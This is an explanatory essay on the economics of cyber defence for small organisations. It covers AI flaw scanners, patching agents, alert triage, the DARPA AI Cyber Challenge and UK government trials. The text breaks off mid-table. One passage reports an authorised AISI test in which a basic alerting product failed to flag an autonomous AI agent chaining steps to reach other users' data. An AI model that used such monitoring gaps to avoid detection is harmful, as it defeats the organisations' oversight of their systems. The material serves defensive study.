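# Can Cheap AI Defence Make Small Organisations Secure?

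## What does it mean for security to have a minimum efficient scale?

Digital security is the work of protecting computers, networks and data from people who would steal, spy on or disable them. Ross Anderson started the field of security economics in 2001, according to CyBOK's *Security Economics* (2024). The field examines who pays for security and who bears the loss when it fails, and size matters to both. A town council with one part-time technician runs much the same software as a ministry and faces some of the same attackers, but has far fewer people to share the cost of defence. The same is true of other small actors, meaning individuals, small firms, charities and volunteer software projects with little or no security staff.

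AI systems now find software flaws, write fixes and watch networks for intruders at prices small actors can consider. Attackers can buy similar systems. Whether small actors will be able to defend themselves depends partly on what "able" means, and two economic definitions can give opposite answers from the same numbers.

### What a defender does

Nearly all software contains mistakes, and a few are *vulnerabilities*, which let an outsider read, change or run things that the maker meant to keep private. An *exploit* is a working way of abusing a vulnerability, and a *patch* is a change to the software that removes the vulnerability. An *unknown flaw* (zero-day) is a vulnerability that the software's maker has not learned of, so nobody has written a patch and every user is exposed to whoever found it. A *known flaw* (N-day) is already public, often with a patch that many users have not installed.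 Sources differ on when a flaw stops being a zero-day. *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (2025), from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), counts a flaw as a zero-day until the maker issues a fix, while the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts it as one only until the maker learns of it.

Defence starts with finding software flaws before an attacker does. Someone then has to write a patch, check that it fixes the flaw without breaking anything else, and install it on every machine that runs the software. Some flaws will still be missed, so a defender also monitors its network for intruders and responds to them by isolating infected machines and restoring lost data. The software's maker does most of the finding and patching. A small organisation such as a dental practice mainly installs other people's patches, sometimes late,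 and looks after its own passwords, backups and staff.

The US standards institute NIST (2024) groups a small business's share of security work under six headings: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. It recommends simple steps: listing the hardware and software the business depends on, turning on automatic updates, asking for a second proof of identity at login, testing backups and writing down whom to call when something goes wrong.

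Only some of these jobs cost more as an organisation grows. A plan for handling an attack takes about as long to write for thirty employees as for three hundred, and a monitoring system needs someone to set it up and someone awake to read its alarms, however few computers it covers. These are *fixed costs*, which do not depend on how much the defender protects. Spending on training and antivirus licences grows with headcount, and the cost of protecting one more person, machine or program is the *marginal cost*. NIST tells businesses that cannot monitor their own networks to hire an outside provider, which spreads the provider's fixed cost across many customers.

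### Who attacks, and with what

Bengio and colleagues describe an attack as a series of stages in which the attacker picks a target and looks for weaknesses, develops the means to exploit them, breaks in, and keeps access long enough to steal or destroy something. Attackers differ a good deal in how much effort they will put into any one victim.

Mass criminals put almost no effort into any one victim. They aim the same fraudulent email or exploit at everyone within reach and collect from whoever is unprotected. This takes little skill, because anyone can find low-level but surprisingly effective tools on the internet, according to *Who are the cyber attackers*, a guide from the British certification company IASME. Targeted criminals choose a victim and fit the attack and the ransom to it, and IASME lists charities and hospitals among their victims as well as international corporations. Money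 or something tradeable for money is the most common motive for attacks, according to NI Cyber Security Centre's *Cyber Threats*, a government page for Northern Ireland. States may instead want secrets or the power to disrupt, and can keep attacking a target that would never be profitable. IASME's example is a 2020 intrusion that reached more than 200 organisations, including NATO and Microsoft, and the British intelligence agency GCHQ saw compelling evidence pointing to Russia.

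An earlier NCSC assessment, *Impact of AI on cyber threat*, used a similar ranking based on skill and resources. It put highly capable states at the top and novices and opportunists at the bottom. In the middle were other capable states, companies that sell to states, and organised crime groups. AI may not improve every group's capabilities by the same amount. In *Five Eyes on AIs* (2026), a commentary on a joint warning from five countries' intelligence agencies, the law firm Mishcon de Reya expects the most advanced AI operations to stay with states that have the money, data and expertise to adapt models or build their own. It expects most other groups to use commercial or open tools to do more of what they already do.

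So protection can only be called adequate against a particular attacker. A charity's defences may stop mass criminal attacks but not delay a state by even an afternoon.

*Frontier models* are the most capable AI models at a given date. Their developers usually control access to them and can refuse customers they suspect of misuse. Anyone can download, run and modify *open-weight models*, so their developers can't refuse access in the same way. Developers meter and price AI use by the *token*, a unit of text, so attackers and defenders can now see from their bills how much it costs to search a program for flaws. Testers assess what a model can do in an attack by running it on a *cyber range*, a simulated computer network.

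The *offence-defence balance* is how much a defender must spend to hold off a given amount of spending by an attacker. Nobody has settled whether AI shifts it towards attackers or defenders. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) collected forty-four ways AI might change cyber conflict and concluded that cyber conflict has too many aspects for a single answer. According to a summary of Lohn's work published by CSET, a policy institute at Georgetown University, defenders gain more than attackers if AI reliably does the tasks that now overwhelm defenders and if defenders keep up with the faster discovery of flaws.

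### Minimum efficient scale

In many industries, the average cost of each unit falls as output grows. *7.5 Costs in the Long Run*, a chapter of an OpenStax economics textbook, gives the example of a hypothetical factory that makes 1,000 alarm clocks at $12 each and a larger one that makes 5,000 at $4 each. Average cost usually levels off eventually. The *minimum efficient scale* is the smallest size at which average cost is close to the lowest attainable.

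In security, the product can be a year's protection for one member of staff. Suppose that an organisation of *n* staff pays *F* + *cn* a year, where *F* is the fixed cost and *c* the marginal cost. Its cost per head is then

*F*/*n* + *c*

which falls towards *c* as *n* grows but never gets there. Strictly, then, no size attains the minimum. The way out is to settle for a size near enough, and the glossary entry in Regulation Body of Knowledge's *Minimum Efficient Plant Size* asks only for a cost "relatively close" to it. If close means within 10%, then *F*/*n* may be at most a tenth of *c*, and the minimum efficient scale is

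*n* = 10*F*/*c*

The 10% is a convention. A tolerance of 5% would double every answer.

As an invented example, suppose *F* is $200,000 and *c* is $500, so that the minimum efficient scale is 4,000 staff. If AI does the fixed part of the work for a tenth of the price, *F* drops to $20,000 and the minimum efficient scale drops to 400 staff, as most people would expect from cheap AI defence. If AI also cuts the marginal cost to a tenth, $50 a head, the minimum efficient scale returns to 4,000, because it depends only on the ratio of *F* to *c*. A 50-person firm's cost per head still falls from $4,500 to $450.

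If AI had cut only the marginal cost, the minimum efficient scale would have risen to 40,000 staff, even though organisations of every size would be paying less than before.

Minimum efficient scale indicates how many producers a market has room for. In OpenStax's example, dishwasher plants reach their lowest cost at 10,000 machines a year, so a market for a million machines supports a hundred plants and a market for 30,000 supports three. If defence is cheapest to produce at a very large scale, we would expect a few large defenders to sell it to everyone else, but that doesn't tell us whether a given small firm can afford it.

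### The affordability threshold

Most people who ask whether AI lets small organisations defend themselves want to know whether those organisations can afford security, not whether a village school gets it within 10% of the lowest price per head in the country. Small organisations pay more than the usual price for many things and survive. The relevant measure is therefore the *affordability threshold*, the smallest size at which an actor can pay for adequate protection out of a given share of its resources.

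Say the budget is *b* dollars a head. The organisation can pay if *F*/*n* + *c* is no more than *b*, which gives

*n* = *F*/(*b* − *c*)

provided that *b* is larger than *c*. With *b* at $1,000, which would be 1% of revenue for a firm that takes in $100,000 per employee, the threshold starts at 400 staff. When AI has cut both costs to a tenth, it stands at 22.

| Invented case | *F* | *c* | Minimum efficient scale | Affordability threshold | Cost per head, 50 staff | Cost per head, 10,000 staff |
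|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $200,000 | $500 | 4,000 | 400 | $4,500 | $520 |
| AI cuts fixed cost only | $20,000 | $500 | 400 | 40 | $900 | $502 |
| AI cuts marginal cost only | $200,000 | $50 | 40,000 | 211 | $4,050 | $70 |
| AI cuts both | $20,000 | $50 | 4,000 | 22 | $450 | $52 |

The threshold depends on wealth as well as size. Before AI, a charity with a budget of $400 a head could not have afforded protection at any size, because the marginal cost alone was $500 a head. After both cuts, it can afford protection if it has at least 58 staff.

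*F* + *cn* is a crude model because it assumes that organisations of every size use the same method. OpenStax explains that in the long run a firm chooses its method of production along with its size, so the true cost curve follows the cheapest method available at each size. A ten-person firm, for example, rents email from a large provider and lets the provider filter it, rather than building a small version of a bank's security department. AI might therefore help small organisations by adding a new method suited to their size, even if it did little for the methods that banks use. Headcount is also the wrong measure of size for some defenders. A volunteer project with two maintainers may have a million users, and its costs depend on how much code there is to check.

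### Three claims that sound alike

People who say that AI will make security affordable for small actors may mean that the same protection will get cheaper, that adequate protection will get cheaper even as attackers improve, or that small actors' disadvantage against large ones will shrink. Any one of these can be true while another is false.

The claim that the same protection gets cheaper is the easiest to check, because the comparison does not involve attackers. One prices a fixed list of tasks, such as scanning a particular program and watching a particular network, before and after the change. Keeping the list fixed is difficult. Smith (1955), in *Survey of the Empirical Evidence on Economies of Scale*, warned that costs at different sizes are comparable only if the product is the same, and gave the example of American tyre makers. The four largest spent 69% more per tyre on selling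 and administration than ten others did, and Smith took the difference as a sign that a big-brand tyre, with its advertising, was a different product. A bank's monitoring service may likewise be a different product from a bakery's, even if both have the same name.

What counts as adequate protection depends on what attackers can do. In the last row of the table, AI has cut both costs to a tenth. Suppose that attackers with the same tools now oblige each defender to do twenty times as much of the fixed work. *F* becomes $400,000, and the affordability threshold is then 422 staff, slightly worse than before AI, even though each task costs a tenth of what it did. Ruling this out requires evidence about attacks as well as prices. Defenders may also adopt AI more slowly than attackers. Bengio and colleagues point out that defenders in critical sectors hesitate to adopt AI tools for which no standard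 quality checks exist, while attackers face no such constraint. What counts as adequate also varies with the defender's size if attackers prefer richer targets, as model-based ratings in the US Office of Financial Research's *Cyberattacks and Firm Size* (2025) suggest.

The disadvantage of being small depends on how it is measured. The 50-person firm pays nearly nine times as much per head as the 10,000-person firm both before and after AI cuts their costs to a tenth, but the gap shrinks from $3,980 a head to $398. For a firm that competes on price, the dollars probably matter more than the ratio, because its wages and rent have not fallen by as much. In the case with stronger attackers, the small firm's disadvantage is greater on either measure. It pays $8,050 a head and the large firm pays $90, so the large firm has gained from AI and the small one has lost. In May 2025 the NCSC expected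 a divide of some kind. It saw only a remote chance that everyone would have access to AI for defence by 2027, and thought it almost certain that a large proportion of systems would fall behind those keeping pace with the threat.

Whether small actors can protect what they own affects how resources and influence are distributed. Those too small to do so must merge, accept a protector or risk losing what they have. They then fall outside the strategy-stealing assumption, which is that a group can hold a share of influence roughly equal to its share of resources by copying what larger groups do.

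## Why has security cost small organisations more?

Before AI tools became cheap, small organisations generally paid more per head for security than large ones, or went without. The cost is hard to measure when firms go without, because surveys record a firm that can't afford a night shift as one that spends little.

### What firms have spent and lost

In recent surveys of security chiefs, smaller firms devoted proportionally more money and staff to security. IANS Research's *How Do You Compare?* (2025) put average security spending at small and mid-sized firms at $3,800 per employee, with smaller firms above the average and larger ones below it. Firms with revenue under $50 million had 1.5 security staff per 100 employees, compared with 0.9 at firms with $600 million to $1 billion. Huntress' *Guide to Cybersecurity Budget Planning* cites another IANS finding that security took 26.1% of IT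 spending in the smaller group and 11.6% in the larger.

A firm that never hired a security chief doesn't appear in such surveys. The 2026 edition, IANS Research's *The Small and Mid-Market Company CISO*, drew on more than 300 security leaders at organisations with revenue under $1 billion, and even the smallest of those are probably much larger than a dental practice. For businesses with fewer than 50 staff, Huntress puts typical spending at $5,000 to $50,000 a year and the price of "full protection" at $2,500 to $2,800 per employee. At those prices a 40-person business would need at least $100,000 a year, twice the top of the typical range. Huntress sells security to small businesses, so its price for full protection may be on the high side, but we would also expect a gap like this if many small businesses buy less security than they need.

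The consultancy Avasant found that the share of IT spending that goes to security hardly varies with an organisation's size. In the 2025 benchmarks quoted in Avasant's *IT Security Making Up More of the IT Budget*, security took 6.3% of IT operating spending at small organisations and 6.9% at very large ones. These figures are hard to reconcile with the 26.1% from IANS, and the two probably sampled different kinds of firm. Small organisations could still spend more on security per employee if they spend more on IT per employee.

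Older studies measured the cost of attacks rather than the cost of defence. Ponemon Institute's *2015 Cost of Cyber Crime Study* (2015), sponsored by Hewlett Packard Enterprise, estimated the annual cost of attacks at 58 US organisations by asking staff about four weeks of attacks and scaling up their answers. It sorted the organisations into four groups by number of seats, meaning users or devices connected to the main network. Attacks cost $1,571 per seat in the group with the fewest seats and $667 in the group with the most. The 2010 figures were $1,291 and $307, so the ratio fell from about four to a little over two. However, Ponemon recruited a new sample each year, and each 2015 group had only about 14 organisations. The smallest organisation had 1,063 seats, and the study left out routine spending on defence.

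An older IBM study of data breaches found a larger gap, with a breach costing $3,533 per employee at organisations with 500 to 1,000 staff and $204 at those with more than 25,000. IBM seems to have divided the average cost of a breach in each group, $2.65 million and $5.11 million, by 750 and 25,000 employees. The gap therefore mostly reflects that a breach cost only about twice as much in total at a very large organisation. These figures are also per breach, and very large organisations may have more breaches.

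### Where the fixed cost comes from

At 1.5 security staff per 100 employees, a twenty-person firm needs a specialist for only 30% of a full-time job, and few specialists will accept so few hours. Tedeschi, Marzi and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,083 managers in Europe and North America for *Managerial Insights on Investment Strategy in Cybersecurity* and found that small and medium firms had about as much trouble recruiting security staff as large ones. But a small firm also has to pay for a full-time specialist it only partly needs, and most don't hire one. In the UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), only 3% of businesses with fewer than ten staff had someone in an IT role looking after security. In those with 10 to 49 staff, the job fell most often to a general office manager.

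Round-the-clock monitoring takes even more people. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on duty at all times takes more than four people working 40-hour weeks, without allowing for holidays. At the same staffing ratio, a firm would need about 280 employees before its security team could cover that one post, even if it did nothing else. Smaller firms use outside providers instead. Interviewees with small teams told the UK researchers that a big advantage of these providers was having someone to act outside working hours.

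Compliance means showing customers, insurers and regulators that the defences exist. The British government endorses the Cyber Essentials certificate, which covers basic controls in five areas, such as firewalls and software updates. The UK survey found that 24% of businesses had controls in all five areas but only 5% held the certificate. Certification is a separate expense that large customers increasingly impose on small suppliers. The share of large businesses requiring suppliers to hold some security certificate rose from 21% to 41% in a year.

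Integration means making security products work with one another and with whatever the organisation already owns. Old equipment makes this expensive. A small health and social care business told the UK interviewers that it couldn't simply find £18,000 for new computers. Someone also has to set up the products and keep using them. The National Cybersecurity Alliance's *2026 Small Business Cybersecurity Awareness & Practices Survey*, which covered 1,000 leaders of small US businesses, found that these businesses don't always use their security tools as they should.

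Small organisations also spend more time per licence choosing what to buy, because finding out whether a product is any good takes about as long for ten licences as for ten thousand. In the UK survey, 69% of large businesses gave security a lot of weight when buying software, compared with 22% of all businesses. One owner of a very small firm had asked their grandchildren for advice but found it too technical.

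### The security poverty line

Wendy Nather, then a research director at the analyst firm 451 Research, called this predicament the *security poverty line*. *The Many Faces of the Security Poverty Line* dates the term to 2011 (Farris, 2026). The line divides organisations that can put mature defences in place from those that cannot (Raywood, 2023). According to the Atlantic Council, quoted by Raywood, organisations below the line lack budget, expertise, capability or influence.

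Budget pays for tools and people, and expertise is knowing how to use them. Capability is being able to carry out what the expert recommends. A clinic may know that its scanner needs an update but be unable to take it out of service. Influence includes power over suppliers. One medium-sized British wholesaler moved to a customer database that did not support a second proof of identity at login. Its IT manager pointed this out during the changeover, but the firm adopted it anyway. A customer worth a tenth of the supplier's revenue might have persuaded the supplier to add the feature.

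The affordability threshold covers only the first item on the list. A grant for software could lift a charity over that threshold but leave it below Nather's line if it had nobody to install the software. Nather argued in a keynote that most guidance, tools and practice are designed for organisations above the line, according to a summary published by Jisc, which provides digital services to British colleges and universities. Small businesses in the UK interviews made a similar complaint about official advice.

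Organisations can also fall below the line without changing size. Nather (2025), in *Falling Off the Edge, and How to Help*, says that one year's budget cuts or a single breach can be enough. None of these accounts gives a figure for the line, so it is hard to say how many organisations are below it. An *open letter to prioritize community cybersecurity* (2024) lists 14,000 school districts, 312,000 nonprofits and 33.2 million small businesses in the United States, but says only that many of them lack the means to stop common attacks.

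### What organisations of each size do

The UK survey is better evidence on small organisations than most surveys. According to its technical report, it samples at random and includes the smallest organisations, which are the overwhelming majority but are often left out of other surveys. Researchers questioned 2,112 businesses and 1,085 charities between August and December 2025. However, the answers are self-reported, only 155 of the businesses were large, and the survey excludes sole traders.

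| Share of UK businesses, 2025/2026 | 1–9 staff | 10–49 staff | 50–249 staff | 250 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained staff in security in the past year | 14% | 33% | 54% | 84% |
| Had a formal security policy | 31% | 52% | 75% | 89% |
| Reviewed risks from direct suppliers | 12% | 22% | 30% | 48% |
| Used an outside security provider | 44% | 64% | 70% | 42% |
| Noticed a breach or attack | 42% | 46% | 65% | 69% |
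| Suffered a cyber crime | 17% | 24% | 41% | 48% |

Firms' use of outside providers rises with size and then falls, as we would expect if the smallest firms can't afford a provider and the largest have their own staff.

Among large businesses, 73% had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, compared with 56% of medium ones and 34% of all businesses. Two-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity at login, and 90% of large businesses used it, compared with 43% of those with fewer than ten staff. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) quotes the previous year's survey, in which 32% of all businesses had the update policy and 40% used two-factor authentication. Two-factor use has since risen to 47%, mainly because more of the smallest firms use it. The change in update policies is too small to mean much.

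Two-factor authentication often comes free with software that a business already has, so a lack of money can't fully explain why most very small firms don't use it. Murphy and Stone suspect that many managers don't expect an attack, or expect it to do little damage. The survey partly supports that view, since the median business put the cost of its most disruptive breach at £0, and even at the 95th percentile the cost for firms with fewer than 50 staff was only £4,000. A rare disaster could still bankrupt a small firm, but a survey of this size would probably miss it.

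The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026) reports a similar gap from 804 respondents in 92 countries. Small organisations were twice as likely as large ones to rate their own resilience insufficient, and 46% of them reported a lack of security skills, against 29% of large ones. "Small" here means revenue under $250 million, so it includes many firms that would count as large in the UK survey. By sector, 37% of NGOs rated their resilience insufficient, compared with 11% of private companies. Among CEOs who rated their organisation's resilience insufficient, 63% named lack of funds as a main obstacle and 56% named lack of skills. This group probably contained about sixteen people, because the percentages published for it are all close to multiples of a sixteenth.

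### What size costs a large organisation

Large organisations have problems that small ones don't. They run more systems, employ more people an attacker might deceive, keep more old software and hold more valuable data. One large British manufacturer said its machines depend on software too old to qualify for Cyber Essentials. In Ponemon's study, insiders and attacks that flood a system with traffic accounted for a larger share of costs at the larger organisations.

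Big organisations are also harder to manage. Murphy and Stone cite the theft of records from the US government's Office of Personnel Management, which investigators blamed partly on internal politics and bureaucracy, and the 2023 breach of Microsoft, which government reviewers blamed partly on an inadequate security culture. Attackers can also get into big organisations through their suppliers. The World Economic Forum found that 65% of large companies named suppliers and other third parties as their greatest challenge, up from 54% a year earlier.

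Large firms also report more attacks. Some of the difference comes from better detection, since 91% of large UK businesses monitored their systems or users in some way, against 48% of all businesses. But large firms exceed small ones by much less in reported attacks than in headcount. If 42% of nine-person firms noticed an attack in a year and every employee brought the same independent risk, practically every 250-person firm would notice one. Only 69% of large firms did. Risk per employee therefore seems to fall with size, at least after large firms have paid for better defences.

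The cost per head *F*/*n* + *c* ignores these problems, because it assumes that each extra employee costs the same to protect. One simple correction is to add a term *dn*, for complications that grow as more people and systems interact:

*F*/*n* + *c* + *dn*

Cost per head is now lowest at *n* = √(*F*/*d*) and rises beyond that size. If AI cut *F* to a hundredth of its current value and didn't change *d*, the cheapest size would shrink to a tenth, and very large organisations would be at a disadvantage they don't have today. Nobody seems to have found this rise in real data. Spending per employee was still falling at the top of IANS's range, near $1 billion in revenue, and Ponemon's cost per seat was lowest in the group that included an organisation with 75,199 seats.

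### Which fixed costs AI could replace

AI is best suited to taking over work that consists of reading, writing and monitoring at all hours. It can do the first check of an alarm at three in the morning, draft a security policy, fill in a customer's questionnaire and explain in plain words what a product does. A twenty-person firm can also buy three-tenths of a specialist's work, which it couldn't do by hiring, so part of what used to be a fixed cost now varies with how much the firm uses.

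Other burdens will probably remain. Someone with authority has to decide whether to disconnect the tills on a Saturday afternoon because of an alarm that may be false. The stricter version of Cyber Essentials requires an outside technical assessment, which a firm's own AI cannot carry out. Old machines still cost money to replace. AI does little to increase a small customer's influence over its suppliers, except perhaps by making it easier to switch. In Nather's terms, AI mainly makes up for missing budget and expertise.

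AI can help partly with integrating and choosing products. It can write the code that connects two systems, but the firm has to give it access to both, and a mistake may stop the business from working. It can compare products, but an owner who couldn't judge a security product may not be able to judge the AI's advice about one. In the World Economic Forum's survey, 54% of all respondents named limited knowledge and skills as an obstacle to using AI for security, and companies with higher revenue were already using it more.

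## What can a small defender now buy, and what does it still cost?

A small firm can now buy AI tools that search its code for flaws, check that the flaws are real and write patches. Someone at the firm still has to review the results, and that review seems to cost more than the AI.

### From scan to patch

Anthropic offers one such scanner as a plugin for Claude Code, its programming tool. Many firms also write their cloud settings as code, which a scanner can read too. The plugin first maps the code. The user chooses how much to scan and can describe how the program runs, although Anthropic warns that an error in this description can hide a vulnerability. AI agents then report possible flaws without human help. Two scans of the same code can turn up different flaws, so Anthropic advises users to scan regularly.

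Some of the proposed flaws are false alarms. OpenAI's help page, *Codex Security*, says the company's rival scanner tries to reproduce each flaw in an isolated environment before reporting it. The launch announcement, *Codex Security now in research preview*, says this filters out more false alarms if the user sets up an environment suited to the program. Anthropic's plugin has separate agents review every finding. A person still has to decide which findings matter, because a flaw that looks critical may sit behind another defence that the AI didn't take into account.

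Both products then write patches. Anthropic's plugin drafts each patch in a scratch copy of the code, and a second agent runs the program's tests when it can and looks for new mistakes. If that agent can't confirm that the patch is sound, the user gets a note explaining why instead of the patch. Neither product is meant to change the user's code by itself. A person has to read the patch, accept it and install it on every machine that runs the program.

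### The AI Cyber Challenge

The AI Cyber Challenge tested most of this sequence with no people involved. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the contest from 2023 to 2025, and seven of 42 teams reached the final. In the final, each team's system had to work alone for about 143 hours, with $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of AI credits. The organisers had planted 63 flaws, most inspired by real past ones, in well-known open-source programs such as the network analyser Wireshark. Some challenges covered a whole program, and others covered only a recent change to one.

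A system could prove a flaw was real by submitting an input that made the program crash or misbehave. It could also submit a patch, a verdict on another tool's warning, or a bundle that linked these. A patch earned up to six points and a proof up to two. Late submissions earned less, and inaccurate ones reduced a team's score.

Together, the seven systems found 54 of the planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). DARPA originally announced 77% and 61%, based on a count of 70 planted flaws that it later corrected. At the semifinal a year earlier, the systems had found 37% and patched 25%. The seven systems also found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 of these, and *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) counted 25. A project that runs only one of the systems should expect to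 find fewer flaws than all seven found together.

DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task. Award slides by the contest's manager, Carney, in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, count any one scored success as a task, whether a proof, a patch, a verdict or a bundle, so $152 is not the cost of fixing a flaw. The slides put total spending at $359,000, of which $82,000 went to AI models and the rest to computing. Dividing the total by the 54 flaws, planted and real, that DARPA says the systems patched gives about $6,600 each. One system working alone would probably cost less per flaw, since the seven often did the same work.

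The patches also needed checking. Zhang and colleagues gave two simpler AI agents an input that triggered each planted flaw and asked for patches. Human reviewers then read the patches that had passed every automatic check and found that 38% of one agent's and 46% of the other's were wrong. Some stopped the crash without removing its cause, and one made an image library produce the wrong colours at edges. The tokens cost about $340. The review took two person-weeks, which at $75 an hour would have cost $6,000, almost 18 times the cost of the tokens. Both agents used a model from February 2025, and current models probably make fewer such mistakes.

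About 84% of the winning team's patches were correct, but for two other finalists the share was below a third. The second- and third-placed systems stopped working partway through the final. Zhang and colleagues concluded that a system applying basic techniques reliably would have come in the top three.

All seven systems are free to download. DARPA released four on 8 August 2025: Team Atlanta's Atlantis (the winner), Trail of Bits' Buttercup, Theori's RoboDuck and Shellphish's Artiphishell. FuzzingBrain, BugBuster and Lacrosse followed. *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half a year later, hardly anyone outside the original teams could use them. Atlantis, for example, needed more than 20 cloud machines and a competition environment that no longer existed.

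Chin and colleagues adapted Atlantis to run on a single 32-core machine. Most of them are at Georgia Tech, which was part of the winning team. They ran it for up to 24 hours on each of eight open-source projects and capped spending on tokens at $50 a run. It found ten previously unknown bugs, three of high severity. If they ran it once per project, the tokens cost at most $40 per bug. This is probably the best evidence that a volunteer project could afford such a system. However, the adapted version works only on programs already set up for OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that runs open-source code on large numbers of test inputs, and someone has to write that setup for any other program. When the paper came out, the projects had fixed three of the bugs, confirmed one and not yet replied about six.

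DARPA also paid the finalists to use their systems on important software after the contest. By March 2026 the finalists had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects and earned $830,000, according to the trade news site Cybersecurity Dive. Organisations that run critical infrastructure were slower to take part. A researcher at Theori said the company had signed agreements with fewer than five of them, partly because some didn't understand how the tools would work on their systems and others couldn't get permission.

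### Trials on British government systems

In 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, used several frontier models to look for misconfigurations in a copy of its own cloud platform. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* assumes an attacker who starts with an ordinary researcher's access and tries to reach other people's data or steal login details. AISI used three methods. A coding agent read the source code as a security reviewer would, an autonomous agent probed the running copy, and a security researcher steered a model by hand and approved each action.

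Having the model read the source code was the easiest method to start and produced the most warnings of serious flaws. Many of the flaws turned out to be less serious than the model had rated them, or impossible to exploit. Some warnings were about AISI's deliberate compromises. Only its most experienced engineers could tell which warnings mattered, so this method took the most staff time.

The other two methods both found a flaw in how the platform separated its users. An ordinary user could chain five steps to reach other people's work and data without those people clicking on anything. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. Token spending was less than £150 for the model that found the path and less than £1,000 for the whole project. AISI gave no figure for staff time, but its engineering, security and cyber teams worked on the project over two weeks.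 Even one full-time person from each team would bring the total to 240 hours.

The trial also tested AISI's security alerting. One basic commercial product didn't flag any of the autonomous agent's activity. A more advanced one, with sensors on the machines, detected repeated attempts to take over login credentials and some unexpected traffic. A small firm that buys only the basic kind could get no alert while an AI agent moves through its systems.

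The UK government also ran weekly hackathons in which nine public bodies used AI to scan code they had already published. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* reports 407 findings in a month for £13,000 in tokens, or about £32 each. Some findings were already known and other defences made up for them, so each new flaw cost more than £32. One of the worst flaws would have let a stranger run commands on a government build server by commenting on a page where developers discuss code changes. The public bodies fixed all the critical weaknesses and found no sign that anyone had exploited them.

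The teams built their own tools. One passed each batch of code through six AI stages that challenged one another's conclusions, and a person then checked every line of the output. Another ran conventional scanners first and had a model investigate what they found. The Centre concluded that the choice of model mattered less than how teams used it, and that agents produce possible findings far faster than people can check them. It didn't publish the cost of staff time. The teams also had help from AISI and NCSC specialists, which a town council would not have.

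### Monitoring and response

*OpenSOC-AI* (2026), which proposes a small AI model for small firms, says that such firms seldom have anyone reading their logs, so most intrusions go unnoticed until they have caused further damage.

Having a frontier model read every log would be expensive. *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a price of $8 per million input tokens for Anthropic's most capable generally available model. If each of 50 computers produced a million tokens of logs a day, reading them once would cost $400 a day, or $146,000 a year. Some models cost far less. In *HIDBench* (2026), which tests models on finding intruders in records of computer activity, the average cost per file on one dataset ranged from $2.94 with Claude Opus 4.6 to one cent with Gemini 2.5 Flash. It is more practical to have ordinary software raise alerts and AI investigate only those. One sample analysis in *HIDBench* used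 about 26,000 tokens and cost 16 cents.

AI does well at investigating security alerts in tests. *SIR-Bench* (2026) gave an AI agent 475 real attacks and 319 false alarms, and the agent caught 97% of the attacks and dismissed 73% of the false alarms. Experienced human analysts typically catch 85% to 90% and dismiss 70% to 80%, although those ranges come from general experience, not from the same cases. In a small firm nearly every alert is likely to be false, so people would spend most of their time on false alarms that the agent failed to dismiss. These mistakes matter even more if the agent can disconnect machines without human approval.

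The strongest field evidence comes from Microsoft, which sells the product. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) compared analysts who had an AI agent to sort reports of fraudulent emails with analysts who didn't. Those with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute of work, and their verdicts were 77% more accurate. They didn't simply accept the agent's verdicts that an email was malicious. But a small business such as a bakery has no analyst, so an office manager who has never investigated an email would have to use the agent. The trial provides little evidence of how well that would work.

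Nobody seems to have published a measured trial of AI monitoring or response in small organisations. Evidence of savings is limited even for organisations in general. *From Hype to ROI* (2026), which models the costs and benefits of AI in security operations, notes that reported savings still rest on indirect measures.

### Prices

GitHub, a website that hosts code, gives every public project, including those run by volunteers, free tools that look for flaws, leaked passwords and risky borrowed components. Firms that keep their code private have to pay. When GitHub (2025) opened its flaw scanner to customers on its Team plan, it charged $30 a month for each person actively contributing code, and the price included AI-written fixes.

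OpenAI charges for its scanner by the token and offers it to subscribers on several plans, including one for small businesses. For teams of two to 200 people, a standard seat costs $20 to $25 a month and a premium seat costs $100 to $125.

Anthropic's plugin works with any paid plan and counts towards the plan's usage allowance, so subscribers who run out have to wait. In *I tried the new Claude Code feature*, Ikeda (2026) describes using up a session's allowance in about 40 minutes and needing five attempts to finish scanning one personal project. Ikeda, whose employer resells Anthropic's products, blamed part of this on careless mistakes.

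A separate managed service monitors code continuously with a more capable model. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude Security*, only customers on its Enterprise plan can buy it, and they pay for tokens but no platform fee. Anthropic is giving eligible customers up to $25,000 of free use a month for two months, until the end of 2026, which gives some idea of what heavy use might cost.

The cost of a scan is hard to predict from the price of tokens. At ten tokens a line, a 100,000-line program contains roughly a million tokens, which Claude Fable 5.2 could read once for $8. But agents may reread the same code many times, and their output costs $40 per million tokens. Trail of Bits' research director told Cybersecurity Dive that companies might spend $50,000 to $75,000 on tokens without realising it and get little useful information. Trail of Bits gives away a competing tool, so it has a reason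 to stress the expense, but Chin and colleagues also warn that a contest system without spending controls can cost more than $1,000 an hour. A small firm should therefore set a spending limit before it starts a scan.

### A rough bill for a 50-person firm

Suppose a firm has 50 staff, 50 computers and two developers who look after its booking website and cloud accounts. It scans its code and cloud settings four times a year, and each scan costs as much as AISI's whole project, converted at $1.30 to the pound. The developers pay the GitHub and OpenAI prices above. Checking a finding takes 45 minutes, about as long as reviewers needed for each case in Zhang and colleagues' test. Analysing an alert costs 16 cents, as in *HIDBench*, and the AI passes on about a quarter of false alarms, as in *SIR-Bench*.

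The other figures are guesses, including the number of findings and alerts, the time each fix or alert takes, the price of alerting software and the $75 hourly cost of skilled work.

| Yearly item | Assumptions | Tokens | Software | Human hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning code and cloud settings | 4 scans at $1,300 | $5,200 | | |
| Scanner subscriptions | 2 developers, $30 + $20 a month each | | $1,200 | |
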